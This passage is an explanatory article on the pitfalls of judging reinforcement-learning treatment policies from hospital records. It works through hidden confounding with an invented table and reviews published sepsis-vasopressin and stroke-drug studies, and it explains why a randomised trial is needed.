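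Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that mortality is lowest where doctors' doses match the policy's. They drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and got the same U-shaped curve both times. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the policies' recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph. The patients whose doses matched were therefore mostly those who had needed little treatment.

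### A cause of treatment missing from the record

More patients would reduce the noise in an estimate, but they would not correct it if doctors acted on a factor that also affects the outcome and is missing from the record. Statisticians call such a factor a hidden confounder. In the following invented example, doctors can see how ill each patient is, but the record contains only the treatment and the outcome.

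| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 19 | 80 | 72 |
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| all 200 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 82 |

The drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 50% to 60% in severe ones. But the record shows only the bottom row, where 82% survived without the drug and 67% with it. With importance weighting, the estimated survival rate for a policy of never using the drug is therefore 82%, well above the doctors' 74.5%. The policy's true survival rate is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. With a million patients in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 82%, but with a narrower confidence interval.

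Pessimism doesn't protect the learner here, because both choices are common in the data. The record would have to include severity so that the weights could be used to compare cases of similar severity.

### A vasopressin rule tested on records from 227 hospitals

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They derived a rule from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin earlier, while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

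Using weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The reward combines deaths with measures such as blood pressure and lactate, so the difference is not a count of lives saved. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment was similar to the rule. If 41% of the other patients died, about 36% of those treated similarly to the rule would have died.

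This is stronger evidence than a graph of matching doses. The result was consistent across three external datasets, and the researchers checked for hidden confounding in several ways. For example, they tested whether the rule appeared to affect whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks, which it could not plausibly do. Such checks can expose some biases but can't rule out all of them. The data lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, either of which might influence both treatment and survival.

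The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not find a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test this rule, so they don't refute it, but they are a reason for caution. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

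Dividing patient records into regular time blocks can hide another problem. Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each stay into one-hour blocks, and Gottesman and colleagues used four-hour ones, but clinicians make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that policies trained on regular blocks can adapt poorly to irregular decisions. Evaluating the policies on records divided in the same way did not reveal this weakness.

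### An improvement that disappeared in stroke records

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined how easily the usual methods produce a false gain. He used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea and a choice of six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. Importance sampling was useless, because the effective sample was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. He relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate value network for the finished policy. This avoids the product of weights but depends on the network's accuracy. (The values that the learning algorithms assigned to their own policies were 5 to 131 times larger.)

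With a typical reward based on disability after three months, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, suggested that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could account for the gain.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from their condition on admission and subtracted the prediction from the outcome in the reward. The gain fell to 0.0033 for the typical reward and 0.0025 for the one with the penalty, and neither gain was statistically significant. He concludes that the original reward had partly measured how ill patients were on admission.

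The new three-month reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction. A test using disability after one year avoids this problem, and in that test the subtraction reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004. In principle, the subtraction should not change a comparison between policies, because it depends only on a patient's condition before treatment and shifts every policy's value equally. The loss of the gain therefore suggests that it came mostly from errors in the learned values. Rhee doesn't claim to have proved that the policy has no benefit, and estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real effect.

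### What a bedside study can measure

A randomised trial avoids both problems. It assigns patients to the new policy at random, so hidden differences in severity balance out on average, and every patient contributes an outcome. The policy still has to be safe enough to try. Gottesman and colleagues recommend starting with policies close to what doctors already do, which are also the policies that researchers can evaluate most reliably from records.

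According to a trial listing on Syfrah, the sepsis policy's developers first showed its recommendations to off-duty intensive care doctors, using batches of pseudonymised patient data. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* then set out an observational study in four British intensive care units to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable. Such a study can find faults in the software, but it can't show whether the policy would save more patients than their doctors would.
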